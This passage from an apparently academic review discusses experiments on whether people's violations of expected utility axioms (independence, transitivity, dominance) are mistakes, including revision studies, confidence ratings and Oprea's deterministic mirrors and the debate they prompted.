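Dietrich and colleagues compare Savage's reasoning with Broome's account of how people reason. Broome doubts that people can become rational just by accepting a requirement of rationality. On his account, a person reasons from attitudes they already have to a new one, by steps that seem right to them. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A may agree that preferences shouldn't run in a circle. But they can't work out from that belief which preference to drop, and no step of reasoning ends in not having a preference.

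Dietrich and colleagues argue that Savage avoided this difficulty because he thought about tickets and money, and formed a new preference from ones he already had, rather than starting from what rationality requires. They don't think his example entitles economists to correct other people's choices. When someone's preferences form a cycle, an outsider knows that at least one has to change, but can't tell which without finding a fault in the thinking behind a particular preference.

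### Arguments on both sides

Many theorists have expected other people to react as Savage did. When Kahneman and Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979, they wrote that people normally correct such departures from expected utility once they notice them. In 2010 the economist Itzhak Gilboa made this reaction a test of rationality, defining behaviour as rational for a person if they don't want to change it after seeing an analysis of it. If people change their choices once they understand the axioms, theorists can reasonably "preach" the axioms to them.

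In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon gave people decisions designed to produce violations, discussed the violations with them, and let them change their answers. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people prepared arguments for and against the sure-thing principle, Savage's name for the idea behind his axiom. Few people changed their answers, but the study had only 29 subjects and the choices were hypothetical.

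Researchers at the University of Osnabrück have since repeated Slovic and Tversky's test online with 147 people, who knew that one of their choices would determine what they earned. In both of the main problems, 75 of the 100 tickets paid the same whichever option a person chose. After choosing, people who broke the sure-thing principle read an argument for following it, while those who followed it read Allais's argument for choosing the safer option in one problem and the riskier option in the other. Everyone then made the two choices again.

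The argument for the principle persuaded 32 of the 60 people who read it, and Allais's argument persuaded 31 of 87, so the number of people breaking the principle hardly changed, from 60 to 61. Before the arguments, the violations went in both directions about equally often. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 people followed Allais's pattern and 11 followed the reverse. This shift is partly due to the design, since nobody read an argument for the reverse pattern.

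The researchers doubt that people switched only to please them, because then they would have switched equally often whichever argument they read. The difference between 53% and 36% suggests that the arguments' content mattered, although some people in both groups could still have switched to please the researchers.

Gilboa's test faces a further difficulty because many people gave up their first answer after reading a single argument, whether that answer violated the axiom or satisfied it. If a change of mind shows that the first answer was a mistake, then the 31 people who gave up answers that satisfied the axiom had been mistaken to satisfy it. An interviewer who presents only Savage's argument would never discover such people.

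### Reconsidering retirement choices

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) let people compare their own answers without arguing for either side. They asked 596 Cornell University students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. The outcomes were amounts of money to spend each year from the age of 65.

All the questions came from one decision tree. At 35, the student chooses between a safe investment and a risky one. The risky one has an even chance of doing well or badly by age 50, when the student again chooses between a safe and a risky option. With one set of amounts, two of the possible plans give these chances.

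| Plan | 50% chance | 25% chance | 25% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safer at 50 if the investment has done well | $150,000 | $108,000 | $52,000 |
| Riskier at 50 if the investment has done well | $108,000 | $225,000 | $52,000 |

Students saw these two plans as lotteries in stages on one screen and saw only the final chances on another. Of the students who later returned for a second session, 26.1% initially chose different plans on the two screens, which violates the reduction of compound lotteries.

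Independence is hard to explain to someone who hasn't studied it, so Benjamin and colleagues split it into six simpler axioms. Together with transitivity, completeness and continuity, the six are equivalent to expected utility theory for decisions made over time. Each requires a person to choose the same way when one feature of the presentation changes.

| Axiom | What should make no difference |
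| --- | --- |
| Irrelevance of background counterfactuals | Whether the person sees what could have happened earlier but didn't |
| Simple actions = state-contingent actions | Whether the person already knows that the decision will arise |
| Irrelevance of counterfactual choices | Whether the person is also planning the choices that come before |
| Shift from nodewise to pairwise | Whether the person chooses step by step or between complete plans |
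| Complete strategies = implied lotteries | Whether an option appears as a plan or as the lottery it produces, and when the uncertainty is resolved |
| Reduction of compound lotteries | Whether a lottery appears in stages or as final chances |

After the first round of choices, a computer found each student's inconsistencies and showed each pair of conflicting choices on one screen. Students said whether it made sense to choose the same way in both questions or to choose differently. They could then change one choice, both or neither. If their choices ran in a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, they could also rank the options. They then went through the remaining conflicts a second time. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students came back and repeated the whole process.

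Over the two sessions, these 237 students went from showing 22.4% of the possible inconsistencies to showing 8.4%. Circular choices fell from 38.1% of the possible cases to 5.3%. Benjamin and colleagues also fitted a standard utility function to the choices, treating departures from it as response noise. The variance of this noise fell by 70%, while average risk aversion did not change systematically.

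A fall in inconsistency doesn't by itself show insight, because people might answer again and happen to give matching answers. Suppose someone slips on 10% of questions. Their answers will conflict in 18% of pairs (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). If they answer only those pairs again, just as carelessly, 18% of them will still conflict, so the overall rate falls to about 3%. But if they also answered the matching pairs again, they would change at least one answer in about 20% of those.

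Benjamin and colleagues also showed students some pairs that were already consistent. Students revised 46.0% of the inconsistent pairs they saw but only 1.9% of these placebo pairs, so they were responding to the conflict rather than just answering again.

The placebo pairs are less informative about pressure to please the experimenter. A student who thinks the experimenter wants matching answers will change a conflicting pair and leave a matching pair alone, which is what the students did. Letting students change both choices reduces this pressure but probably doesn't remove it. Benjamin and colleagues call such effects the central limitation of this kind of experiment.

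Better evidence against it comes from the one axiom that didn't follow the trend, the irrelevance of background counterfactuals. Students saw one version of the question with only the choice in front of them, and another that also showed, greyed out, what could have happened but had not. They kept choosing differently in the two versions, with no sign of a decline over the repeated rounds. A general wish to give matching answers should have affected this axiom too.

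This exception matters for the interviewee. If getting nothing feels worse after she has turned down a sure $400, she also cares about what might have happened. The students' answers suggest that such preferences can survive reflection, even when people correct most of their other inconsistencies. But a student who didn't notice the greyed-out branches on the reconsideration screen would have seen no reason to match the answers.

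### Choosing a rule before breaking it

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people which axioms they wanted to follow before showing them any violations. They think people are less likely to change a choice out of embarrassment if the advice comes from a rule they chose themselves. Their main experiment had 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University.

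Each axiom appeared as a rule, with coloured circles standing for unknown gambles. Participants decided whether to let the rule choose for them where it applied. Under the transitivity rule, for example, someone who chose A over B and B over C would automatically receive A rather than C. Those who declined the rule would choose between A and C themselves. Any of these decisions could determine a participant's pay.

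Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered participants the opposite of each axiom, to find out whether people would accept any rule they saw. Under the opposite of transitivity, someone who prefers A to B and B to C should get C rather than A. About 85% of participants adopted a typical axiom, while about 10% adopted its opposite.

Participants then made 33 choices between gambles, many taken from earlier experiments that had produced violations. Adopting an axiom didn't help people follow it. Those who had adopted an axiom broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

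When a participant's choices conflicted with a rule they had adopted, they saw the two side by side. They could drop the rule, change the choices, do both or leave everything as it was. Across 468 conflicts with the axioms, participants changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47%, dropped the axiom in 13% and left the conflict unresolved in 37%. In the remaining 3%, they did both or made changes that still didn't fit.

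The averages don't show the large differences between axioms. The last column shows how often people changed their choices to fit the opposite rule when the two conflicted.

| Axiom | Left the conflict | Dropped the axiom | Changed choices to fit the axiom | Changed choices to fit its opposite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives: an option chosen from three is also chosen from two of them | 19% | 2% | 78% | 14% |
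| Transitivity | 17% | 5% | 66% | 0% |
| Consistency: a person who chooses p over q always does so | 13% | 0% | 79% | 43% |
| Branch independence: swapping a shared part of two gambles for another leaves the choice the same | 41% | 0% | 55% | 25% |
| Independence | 47% | 16% | 34% | 24% |
| Dominance: a gamble with better chances of the higher prizes is chosen | 49% | 21% | 29% | 44% |

For the first two axioms, people changed their choices to fit the axiom in most conflicts and seldom changed them to fit its opposite. For independence, which the interviewee's common ratio pattern breaks, they changed their choices to fit the axiom in 34% of conflicts and to fit its opposite in 24%, and overall responses didn't differ significantly between the two. Some of these comparisons rest on very few cases, including only seven conflicts with the opposite of consistency.

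Nielsen and Rehbeck collected more data on independence in an online experiment with 500 people. Three quarters adopted the axiom and a quarter adopted its opposite. In each group, when people's choices conflicted with their rule, they changed the choices to fit it 31% of the time. People who adopt an absurd rule may differ from those who adopt a sensible one, and those who adopted the opposite of independence did show less understanding of the task. Even so, the experiment gives little reason to think that people who revise towards independence have discovered that the axiom is right.

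The online participants also took a test of cognitive reflection, made up of questions whose obvious answer is wrong. People with below-average scores changed their choices to fit independence in 36% of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 17%. People with above-average scores were less likely to side with independence, changing their choices in 27% of conflicts and dropping the axiom in 30%. People who dropped the axiom also took longer before their first click, 41 seconds against 28. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that faster participants may have had a stronger preference for the axiom, and that slower ones may have been nearly indifferent or confused. The slower participants may also have thought more about the choice.

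### Why the experiments disagree

Two later papers question how far Nielsen and Rehbeck's main result extends. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the original data and ran a new experiment with 451 people, focused on the independence of irrelevant alternatives. They confirmed that people want to follow the axioms. But they found evidence that people treat violations as mistakes for only two of the six axioms, the independence of irrelevant alternatives and transitivity, which have the largest gaps in the table.

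A lack of evidence that violations are mistakes doesn't show that people commit them on purpose. Bayle and colleagues suggest that the other axioms may be harder, so that people don't recognize a violation even when someone points it out.

In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) went further and concluded that most clear violations are intentional. They changed several parts of Nielsen and Rehbeck's design.

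| | Nielsen and Rehbeck | Herweg and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules on offer | Axioms, their opposites and meaningless rules | Axioms only |
| Name for a rule | Decision rule | Choice assistant |
| What people saw of each gamble | Its prizes and their chances | The prize it pays on each number from 1 to 100 |
| Who could revise | People who had adopted an axiom and then broken it | Everyone |
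| What they revised | One violation at a time | All the choices about an axiom together, including consistent ones |

How the gambles are presented could matter because it can reveal a reason for breaking an axiom. In one of Herweg and colleagues' questions, the same random number determines what each gamble pays.

| | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First gamble | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
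| Second gamble | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles give a 20% chance of €30. The first gives a 62% chance of at least €9 and the second only 58%, so choosing the second violates dominance. But a person who takes the first gamble has a 20% chance of getting nothing when the second would have paid €30. Someone who hates that prospect may choose the second gamble on purpose. A list that gives only each gamble's prizes and chances doesn't show this reason.

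In the main experiment, 237 people in Bonn decided whether to adopt each of four axioms: dominance, transitivity, consistency and branch independence. They adopted each axiom less often than Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants had. Adoption rates ranged from 83% for dominance to 40% for branch independence. After making 20 choices, they reviewed their decisions about each axiom in turn.

Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person changed the choices to fit the axiom and endorsed it in the end, and as intentional if the person kept violating the axiom and didn't endorse it in the end. There were 948 cases, four decisions for each of 237 people. Of these, 59% had no violation and another 16% were hard to classify. Of the rest, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes. The intentional share was 45% for dominance, about three quarters for transitivity and consistency,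 and 91% for branch independence, which people also violate when they give the popular answers to Allais's original problem.

The researchers then tested two of the design differences separately. To test the display, they gave the same choices to another 112 people in Nielsen and Rehbeck's format, which shows only the prizes and their chances. Nobody violated dominance, because the better gamble was easy to spot. For the other axioms, the share of violations that were intentional stayed between 71% and 87%, close to the earlier result. The display therefore affects how often people break an axiom, but it doesn't seem to explain why one team found mostly mistakes and the other mostly intentional violations.

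Leaving out everyone who hadn't adopted the axiom at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did, made a much larger difference. When Herweg and colleagues did this, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom. It fell from 45% to 13% for dominance, from 91% to 63% for branch independence, and to a little under half for transitivity and consistency.

Leaving these people out makes mistakes look more common, because someone who rejects an axiom from the start and then violates it has no conflict to resolve. But including them can make mistakes look too rare, because declining an axiom only meant that the person would rather make the choice themselves. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that someone who agrees with a rule, and expects to follow it anyway, has little reason to hand the decision over.

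Herweg and colleagues' intentional violations could therefore include violations by people who merely wanted to choose for themselves, didn't see that they had broken an axiom, and left everything unchanged. When the researchers considered whether fatigue might explain their result, they found that people had changed their decision about the axiom in 29% of the intentional cases, against 3% of the mistakes. Dropping an axiom after seeing one's own violations is good evidence of intention, but in the other 71% of the intentional cases the person had declined the axiom from the beginning. Participants had to answer questions about the instructions before each stage, but this doesn't establish that they understood each violation, as the sense of "intentional" used here requires.

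Nobody has yet isolated the effect of the opposite rules. They might have made the axioms look attractive by comparison, which would help explain why 82% of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants adopted branch independence but only 40% of those in Bonn did. The two teams also explained the axioms with different pictures and words, so the opposite rules may not be the cause.

The effect of reviewing several choices together is also unknown. People may be more likely to see a single violation as a slip, and to recognize a policy they want to keep when they see two violations of the same kind side by side. Showing people their consistent choices as well makes it less obvious that the experimenter is looking for errors. Nielsen and Rehbeck left out such placebo reviews because they expected people to tire.

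### Asking people for their reasons

People can make the same revision for different reasons, and some researchers have asked them why. Benjamin and colleagues had part of their sample explain, in their own words, why they had revised their choices or kept them. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants wrote that the choices that conflicted with the rules were "the ones that troubled me most", and switched them all to what the rules recommended. People like this may treat an axiom more as a way to settle a close decision than as a standard they had failed to meet.

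Asking people for their reasons can also help distinguish two kinds of odd answer. In an interview about health, someone who gives a worse state of health a higher utility than a better one may have been confused or inattentive. Someone who gives the same answer to every question may also have been inattentive, but may instead have a considered objection. For example, a person who refuses on principle to accept any risk of death will give every condition short of death a utility of 1. An analyst who drops both kinds of answer without asking could discard a strong preference along with the mistakes.

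The reason someone gives afterwards isn't always the one they acted on. The interviewee might say she took the $400 to avoid disappointment because this sounds better than admitting she misread 45%. The interviewer can check whether her reason fits her other answers. For example, if she dreads missing out on a sure amount, she should also be reluctant to give up a sure $160 for a gamble.

### How much a revision shows

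When a person changes an answer, the interviewer learns that the first answer wasn't a firm preference. Whether it was a mistake depends on why they changed it. They may have seen an error, wanted to please the interviewer, or been nearly indifferent between the options. Nielsen and Rehbeck acknowledge that their experiment can't identify indifference.

Demand effects are hard to rule out in a private interview, where the client knows who is asking. The interviewer can at least avoid pushing the client only toward the axiom by presenting Savage's and Allais's arguments together, mixing in some pairs that the client answered consistently, and making it as easy to reject the axiom as to change an answer. The opposite rules in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment are a warning about how to interpret revisions. If a client would revise just as readily to fit a bad rule, the interviewer shouldn't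 treat a revision to fit a good one as a discovery about what the client wants.

When a person keeps an answer, the interviewer needs to know whether they understood the conflict. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's main experiment, people most often left conflicts unresolved when they involved the three axioms about mixing gambles. The researchers couldn't tell whether people disliked what these axioms implied or found the explanation hard to follow. An interviewer could ask the person to restate the conflict in their own words, or to come up with another pair of answers that would break the same axiom. Tests that don't depend on revision can provide a further check.

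The conflicts that people left unresolved, more than a third of the total, are the hardest to interpret. Here people still wanted the axiom to determine their choices in general, and still wanted the choices that broke it. Fatigue probably explains why they left some of these conflicts unresolved. People left 31% of conflicts unresolved the first time they faced a given axiom and 40% the last time, a difference that could be due to chance. In a version where declining a rule cost $1, the figures were 33% and 65%, which is much stronger evidence of fatigue.

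Others may not have wanted to resolve the conflict. Gilboa and his colleagues argue that a person can reasonably accept a rule as a general guide and still make an exception in a particular case. If the interviewee endorses independence but keeps both of her common ratio answers, she may see the sure $400 as such an exception. The interviewer shouldn't record this as a mistake, because the interviewee hasn't corrected it. But it also isn't clearly an intentional violation until she can explain what she is making an exception to.

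A client's revision would be most informative if she changed one answer, explained what she had overlooked, and applied the same reasoning to new amounts some weeks later without a prompt. Keeping both answers would be equally informative if she could state the case for independence and say why it didn't persuade her. If she does change an answer, it matters which one, because a client who misjudges 45% can reason her way to the wrong answer in both questions. The interviewer should therefore check how she understands the 45% before asking her to make her answers agree.

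## Testing for misunderstanding, low confidence and the same errors without risk

Because revisions are hard to interpret, economists have also looked for signs of error that don't depend on people changing their choices. An interviewer can check whether the person understood the options, ask how confident they are in each choice, or look for the same pattern in a task without risk, where the pattern has to be an error.

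Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, compared these tests in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. They call a choice improvable if a planner who had the person's information and aims but optimized perfectly would choose differently. They avoid the word "mistake" because a quick rule of thumb can be worth using for the effort it saves, even if it sometimes leads to the worse option. They also doubt that anyone can prove a person's aims wrong. If someone knows everything about the health effects of sugary drinks and still thinks the pleasure is worth it, no further fact could correct them.

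Failing one of these tests is a reason to stop treating a choice as evidence of what the person wants, but passing one doesn't rule out other kinds of error. Bernheim and colleagues therefore worry more about a test that flags good choices than about one that misses bad ones, because another test might still catch the bad ones.

### Checking what the person understood

In the main experiment, 999 Americans chose between a bag of coloured tickets that paid a sure amount and one that gave a chance of winning $30. The sure amount was always $1 more or $1 less than the gamble's average payoff, for example $16 or $14 against a 50% chance of $30. Someone who cared only about average payoffs would take the sure amount half the time. Other questions divided both chances of winning by five, as in the invented interviewee's scaled-down question.

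Before each choice, two thirds of the participants filled in a table with the chance of drawing each colour and its payoff. They took the sure amount 74% of the time, which economists call small-stakes risk aversion. In the scaled-down questions, they chose the safer option 15 percentage points less often. This gap is the common ratio pattern at the group level, where noise can also produce it.

People filled in 11% of the comprehension-check tables incorrectly. Both patterns were weaker in those cases, but they should have been stronger if misunderstanding caused them. Compared with cases where the table was correct, the share of people's choices that went to the sure amount was lower (67% rather than 75%), and so was the common ratio gap (8 points rather than 15).

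To find out how many errors the check misses, Bernheim and colleagues also gave people a riskless version of every question. Every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, but the amount could appear as a formula. For example, the choice between $16 and a 50% chance of $30 became a choice between $16 and 0.5 × $30, which is $15, so anyone who wants more money should take the $16.

People chose the smaller amount 11% of the time. They did so in 35% of cases when their table was wrong but only about 3% when it was right, so checking the table is a good way to find unreliable choices. Even so, about a quarter of the wrong choices came with a correct table.

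Some people worked out both amounts correctly and then took the smaller one. Bernheim and colleagues suspect that some of them didn't trust their arithmetic and preferred an amount they hadn't had to calculate. When people made this error and only one of the options needed a calculation, they chose the option that didn't need one 68% of the time.

More errors can go undetected with a gamble, because understanding it involves more than comparing two fixed amounts. Adding questions to the check wouldn't fully solve this. For instance, an interviewer could ask for the gamble's average payoff, but a person who doesn't care about averages could get it wrong and still choose well.

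The interviewer can ask the invented interviewee to restate the certainty question in terms of 100 tickets. She should say that the $400 option pays on every ticket, while the other pays $1,000 on 45 tickets and nothing on 55. If she can't, the interviewer should set her answer aside and explain the question again. A correct description shows that she understood the question, but she may still misjudge the 45% chance.

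### Asking how confident the person is

After each choice, participants also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Psychologists have used such ratings since the 1880s, and in perceptual tasks with a right answer, the ratings often predict performance well. More recently, economists have treated low confidence as a sign of error in choices that have no obvious right answer.

Bernheim and colleagues examined the confidence ratings of people who made all their choices before filling in any tables. Confidence was below 50 for 11% of the gambling choices. People took the sure amount in 43% of those choices and 78% of the others. The common ratio gap was −15 points for low-confidence choices and +19 points for the rest. An analyst who discarded the low-confidence choices would therefore find both patterns stronger, and would conclude that the people who don't show them are making errors.

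That conclusion assumes that low confidence means "I may have chosen badly". To find out what people meant, Bernheim and colleagues gave 600 new participants eight possible reasons for being less than fully confident. They illustrated each reason with an example of a man choosing between two social events. They then tested whether participants could match reasons to new examples, and 83% got at least three of four right. Participants then rated how well each reason fitted their own choices.

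| Reasons that suggest the choice could be improved | Reasons that don't |
| --- | --- |
| I may have misunderstood the options. | There is more than one right way to think about what I want. |
| I may have applied my own criteria wrongly. | I don't know how I will feel about the outcome. |
| I haven't thought carefully about what I want. | The option I chose may turn out badly. |
| I used a mental shortcut that may be wrong. | I find the options almost equally good. |

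For choices between gambles, a reason from the left-hand column received the top rating in only 22% of cases, and one from the right-hand column did in 87% (the total exceeds 100% because of ties). In half of all cases, a top-rated reason was that the chosen option might turn out badly. Someone who picks a 9% chance of $1,000 will probably win nothing, so they may report low confidence even if they are sure the gamble was worth taking. This also helps explain why people were more confident when they took the sure amount.

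For riskless choices, reasons from the left-hand column ranked first in 52% of cases. The same confidence rating can therefore mean different things in different tasks.

### Cognitive uncertainty

The economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber have done much of the work on confidence in economic choices. They measure cognitive uncertainty, which *Note on When are Decisions Improvable* defines as uncertainty about which decision is best, judged before the outcome is known and given whatever preferences one has. This is narrower than a general feeling of doubt. People can have it because they don't know their own preferences, or because they don't know how to combine probabilities and amounts into a choice. Enke and Graeber give themselves as an example, since they aren't sure what share of their investments they should hold in equities.

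In 2023 they showed how this uncertainty can produce answers that look like probability weighting. A person who isn't sure how much a given chance is worth may stay close to some default value, and so react too little when the chance changes. For example, if the default is 50% and the person moves a fifth of the way from the stated chance towards it, they will treat a 10% chance as 18% and a 90% chance as 82%, overvaluing the small chance and undervaluing the large one.

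A pull of this size would also explain both the invented interviewee's common ratio choices. Her halving questions used only 50% chances, which the pull doesn't change, so u(400) is still 0.50. If she treats a certain outcome as certain, she sees the two questions as follows.

| Question | Safer option | Riskier option | Her choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certainty question | 0.50 | 45% treated as 46%, worth 0.46 | Safer |
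| Scaled-down question | 20% treated as 26%, worth 0.13 | 9% treated as 17%, worth 0.17 | Riskier |

At the true probabilities, the options in the scaled-down question are worth 0.10 and 0.09, so her error is choosing the 9% chance. If she instead misjudges chances according to Tversky and Kahneman's weights, her error is choosing the sure $400. So even an interviewer who is convinced that the interviewee misjudges probabilities needs to know how she misjudges them before advising her to change either answer.

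Because Enke and his coauthors have a precise concept in mind, Bernheim and colleagues repeated their own study of people's reasons using wording from Enke's research. They asked 349 new participants how certain they were that an option was "actually your best decision", given their preferences and the available information. Reasons suggesting that the choice could be improved now came top in 38% of the gambling cases, up from 22%, but the other reasons still came top in 81%. More careful wording seems to help, but not enough to make low confidence a reliable sign of error.

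This doesn't refute Enke and Graeber's account, because cognitive uncertainty and improvability differ. Someone torn between two reasonable attitudes to risk is uncertain which decision is best, but a planner couldn't necessarily choose better for them. Bernheim and colleagues accept that low confidence may still be associated with weak reactions to changes in a question. In their data, low confidence was associated with weaker reactions for riskless choices but stronger reactions for gambles.

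If the interviewee rates her confidence at 90 for the sure $400 and 55 for the 9% chance, the interviewer should keep the second answer and ask why she is less sure. She may just mean that she'll probably get nothing, which is no reason to doubt her choice. But if she says she couldn't work out what 9% was worth, the interviewer has reason to go through the question with her again.

### The same pattern without risk

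In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024), the economist Ryan Oprea compared gambles with tasks that resemble them but have a right answer. He asked people to value sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 10 boxes held $25 and 90 held nothing. In the lottery version, a computer opened one box at random and paid what was inside, so the set gave a 10% chance of $25. In the other version, which he calls a deterministic mirror, the computer opened all the boxes and paid the total divided by 100. Ten boxes of $25 make $250, so the mirror paid $2.50 for certain.

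Oprea measured how much a set was worth to someone by offering a list of choices between the set and sure amounts that rose in $1 steps. The amount at which the person switched gave their valuation. For a lottery, this is a certainty equivalent, and any value might reflect the person's attitude to risk. A mirror has no risk, so someone who values this one at $5 would turn down a sure $4 to get $2.50.

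The main experiment had 184 participants, each of whom valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors. The lottery valuations showed the familiar fourfold pattern, which economists usually attribute to probability weighting. People overvalued 10% and 25% chances of a gain and undervalued 75% and 90% chances. They also paid too much to avoid an unlikely loss and too little to avoid a likely one.

People valued the mirrors nearly the same as the lotteries. Overall, the fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors, and the median difference between a person's two valuations was zero for every set. Oprea also tested loss aversion with even chances of a gain or a loss. Loss aversion was about 80% as strong in mirrors, even though the people who chose as if they were loss averse faced no possible loss.

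Oprea relies on comparing individuals, because similar averages alone don't show that the errors have a common source. People whose mirror valuations departed furthest from the correct amounts, in the usual direction, also tended to show the strongest pattern in lotteries, with a correlation of 0.62. 75% of participants said they had used identical or mostly similar strategies for both. If the pattern came purely from preferences about risk, people would show it in lotteries but not in mirrors, which was true of only 14% of participants.

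Oprea infers from this that much of the pattern is not a risk preference. He thinks lotteries and mirrors are both hard to value, and that people save effort by making a rough estimate. He uses "mistake" to mean any failure to choose according to one's own preferences, even if it results from a shortcut worth taking, so his mistakes are close to what Bernheim and colleagues call improvable choices. Using 4 boxes instead of 100 to simplify the arithmetic made little difference. When he raised the stakes fivefold and tested university students, the fourfold pattern was 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was 54% as strong.

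Oprea claims that lottery valuations are unlikely to reveal people's risk preferences reliably, not that people have no such preferences. He concludes that policymakers shouldn't use theories such as prospect theory to judge what is good for people. If he is right, an interviewer shouldn't leave probability weights in a client's function just because they fit the client's answers.

### Confusion about the mirrors

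Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed Oprea's data in 2025 and concluded that many participants hadn't understood the experiment. Before valuing the boxes, participants had answered four multiple-choice questions about a lottery and four about its mirror, and 75% of participants made at least one error. Among the 25% who made no errors, the median valuation of the mirrors was at or near the correct amount, while the median valuation of the lotteries still followed prospect theory. Simonsohn summarized the argument on Data Colada, a blog about research methods.

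Simonsohn gives two reasons why confused people might value mirrors like lotteries. Some may have thought the mirrors were lotteries, and others may have answered more or less at random. Random answers on a price list produce the fourfold pattern because, on a list from $0 to $25, they average about $12.50, which is far too high for a 10% chance of $25 and far too low for a 90% chance. People who answer carelessly will do so for both lotteries and mirrors, so carelessness could also explain the correlation between their valuations of the two.

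Independent evidence suggests that some participants were confused. In Oprea's experiments, 21% of participants at least once valued a worse prospect above a better one, such as a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Even among participants who made no errors on the comprehension questions, 12.4% did this.

Oprea (2025) replies in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the critics' result depends on using the median. If one excludes everyone who made an error but uses the mean, the mirrors still show the fourfold pattern and loss aversion, and the correlation between lotteries and mirrors remains about as strong. He calls the median a "knife's edge" statistic for these data because the median person happens to fall in the small part of the distribution where mirrors and lotteries differ. About three quarters of the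 errors people made with mirrors were in the direction prospect theory predicts.

Both sides can be right about the numbers. Suppose 80% of people value the $2.50 mirror correctly and 20% answer at random, with an average of $12.50. The median is then $2.50, but the mean is 0.8 × 2.50 + 0.2 × 12.50 = $4.50. For the mirror of a 90% chance, the median is the correct $22.50 and the mean is $20.50. The means show the fourfold pattern although most people made no error. Oprea's data may not look like this, but we can't tell from the means alone whether many people share a bias or a few people are careless.

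Oprea also disputes how many people were confused. He designed the questions to teach people the rules, and participants had to correct each wrong answer before going on. The error rate on the mirror questions fell by more than half from the first to the last. Three questions could reveal whether someone mistook mirrors for lotteries, and only 10% of participants gave answers consistent with that mistake on all three. People who made more errors also showed a stronger pattern in the lotteries, which confusing mirrors with lotteries wouldn't explain. Low effort would explain it, but so would the random answering that Simonsohn describes.

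The two sides now disagree less about what participants did than about what to call it. In *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea says that Simonsohn's "measurement error" is what the mirrors were meant to measure, because people who find a valuation difficult give rough or careless answers. Simonsohn agrees that such errors can produce the patterns prospect theory predicts. But he argues that they were far more common in Oprea's confusing experiment than in earlier ones, so they can't show that the earlier results were errors too. The difference between 21% and 3% is good evidence for Simonsohn's argument.

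Simple choices between two options avoid the problem with price lists, because random answers pull the results towards 50:50 instead of towards the fourfold pattern. Wu ran such an experiment and found large differences between lotteries and mirrors, but another economist, Ferdinand Vieider, reported that choices between mirrors were nearly identical to choices between lotteries.

Repeating questions can show whether a single client is answering at random, but it would not detect a client who applies the same rough method every time.

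### Wakker's objection

Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that people can show the pattern without risk but rejects the conclusion Oprea draws from it. Wakker points out that Kahneman and Tversky never limited their theory to risk. In 1979 they based it partly on general facts about perception, such as how people judge temperature relative to what they are used to. They also wrote that the departures from expected utility lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences". Finding the same irrational pattern in riskless tasks therefore supports their theory.

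Part of the disagreement is about the word "preference". Economists usually mean revealed preferences, which may be irrational, but Oprea uses the word only for a ranking that is relevant to the person's welfare. Wakker says that in Oprea's sense, the claim that probability weighting isn't a true preference repeats what Kahneman and Tversky already thought. In the usual sense the claim is false, because a preference about gambles is still one even if it resembles preferences about other things.

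Wakker and Oprea would both advise an interviewer to remove the weights from a function meant for guiding decisions, and Wakker and his colleagues designed their correction method to do this. But Kahneman and Tversky's opinion that the weights are irrational is not evidence that they are. Buchak thinks a person can rationally give extra weight to bad outcomes. The similar errors people make with mirrors count against her view only if those errors and the person's choices between gambles have the same cause.

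### When people know there is no risk

Bernheim and colleagues looked for that cause. In their riskless questions, the answers of people who didn't fill in any tables until the end seemed to confirm Oprea's finding. These people chose the option corresponding to the sure amount 64% of the time, though it was better in only half of the questions. The common ratio gap was 14 points. By this test, small-stakes risk aversion and the common ratio pattern are improvable, whereas the confidence ratings had pointed to people who lack them.

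The match became much weaker when the researchers made it clearer that the riskless questions had no risk. The table shows how often people chose the sure amount, or the option corresponding to it. It also shows how many percentage points higher this rate was than the rate at which they chose the safer option in the scaled-down questions. Someone who always chose the higher average payoff would score 50% on the first measure and 0 on the second.

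| Version of the experiment | Gambles: sure amount | Gambles: common ratio gap | Riskless: same option | Riskless: common ratio gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tables after all choices | 76% | 17 | 64% | 14 |
| Tables before each choice | 74% | 15 | 55% | 6 |
| Reminder that there is no risk | 77% | 14 | 56% | 8 |
| Format like Oprea's | 78% | 14 | 60% | 4 |
| Format like Oprea's, with a reminder | 76% | 10 | 53% | 2 |

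In the tables they filled in before choosing, people described at least one option as risky in 12% of the riskless questions. In those cases, they chose the option corresponding to the sure amount 71% of the time, with a common ratio gap of 23 points. In the other riskless questions, the figures were 53% and 4 points. Most of the match therefore came from people who treated a riskless question as a gamble and applied their usual attitude to risk. They misunderstood the riskless question, which doesn't show that they choose badly between real gambles.

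Someone could object that the new questions were too easy. Oprea expected some ways of presenting mirrors to weaken the pattern. If an interviewer told people what a mirror was worth, they would stop making errors with it, but they would still face the difficult task of deciding how much they dislike the risk in a lottery. On this view, a weaker match doesn't show that choices between lotteries are free of error.

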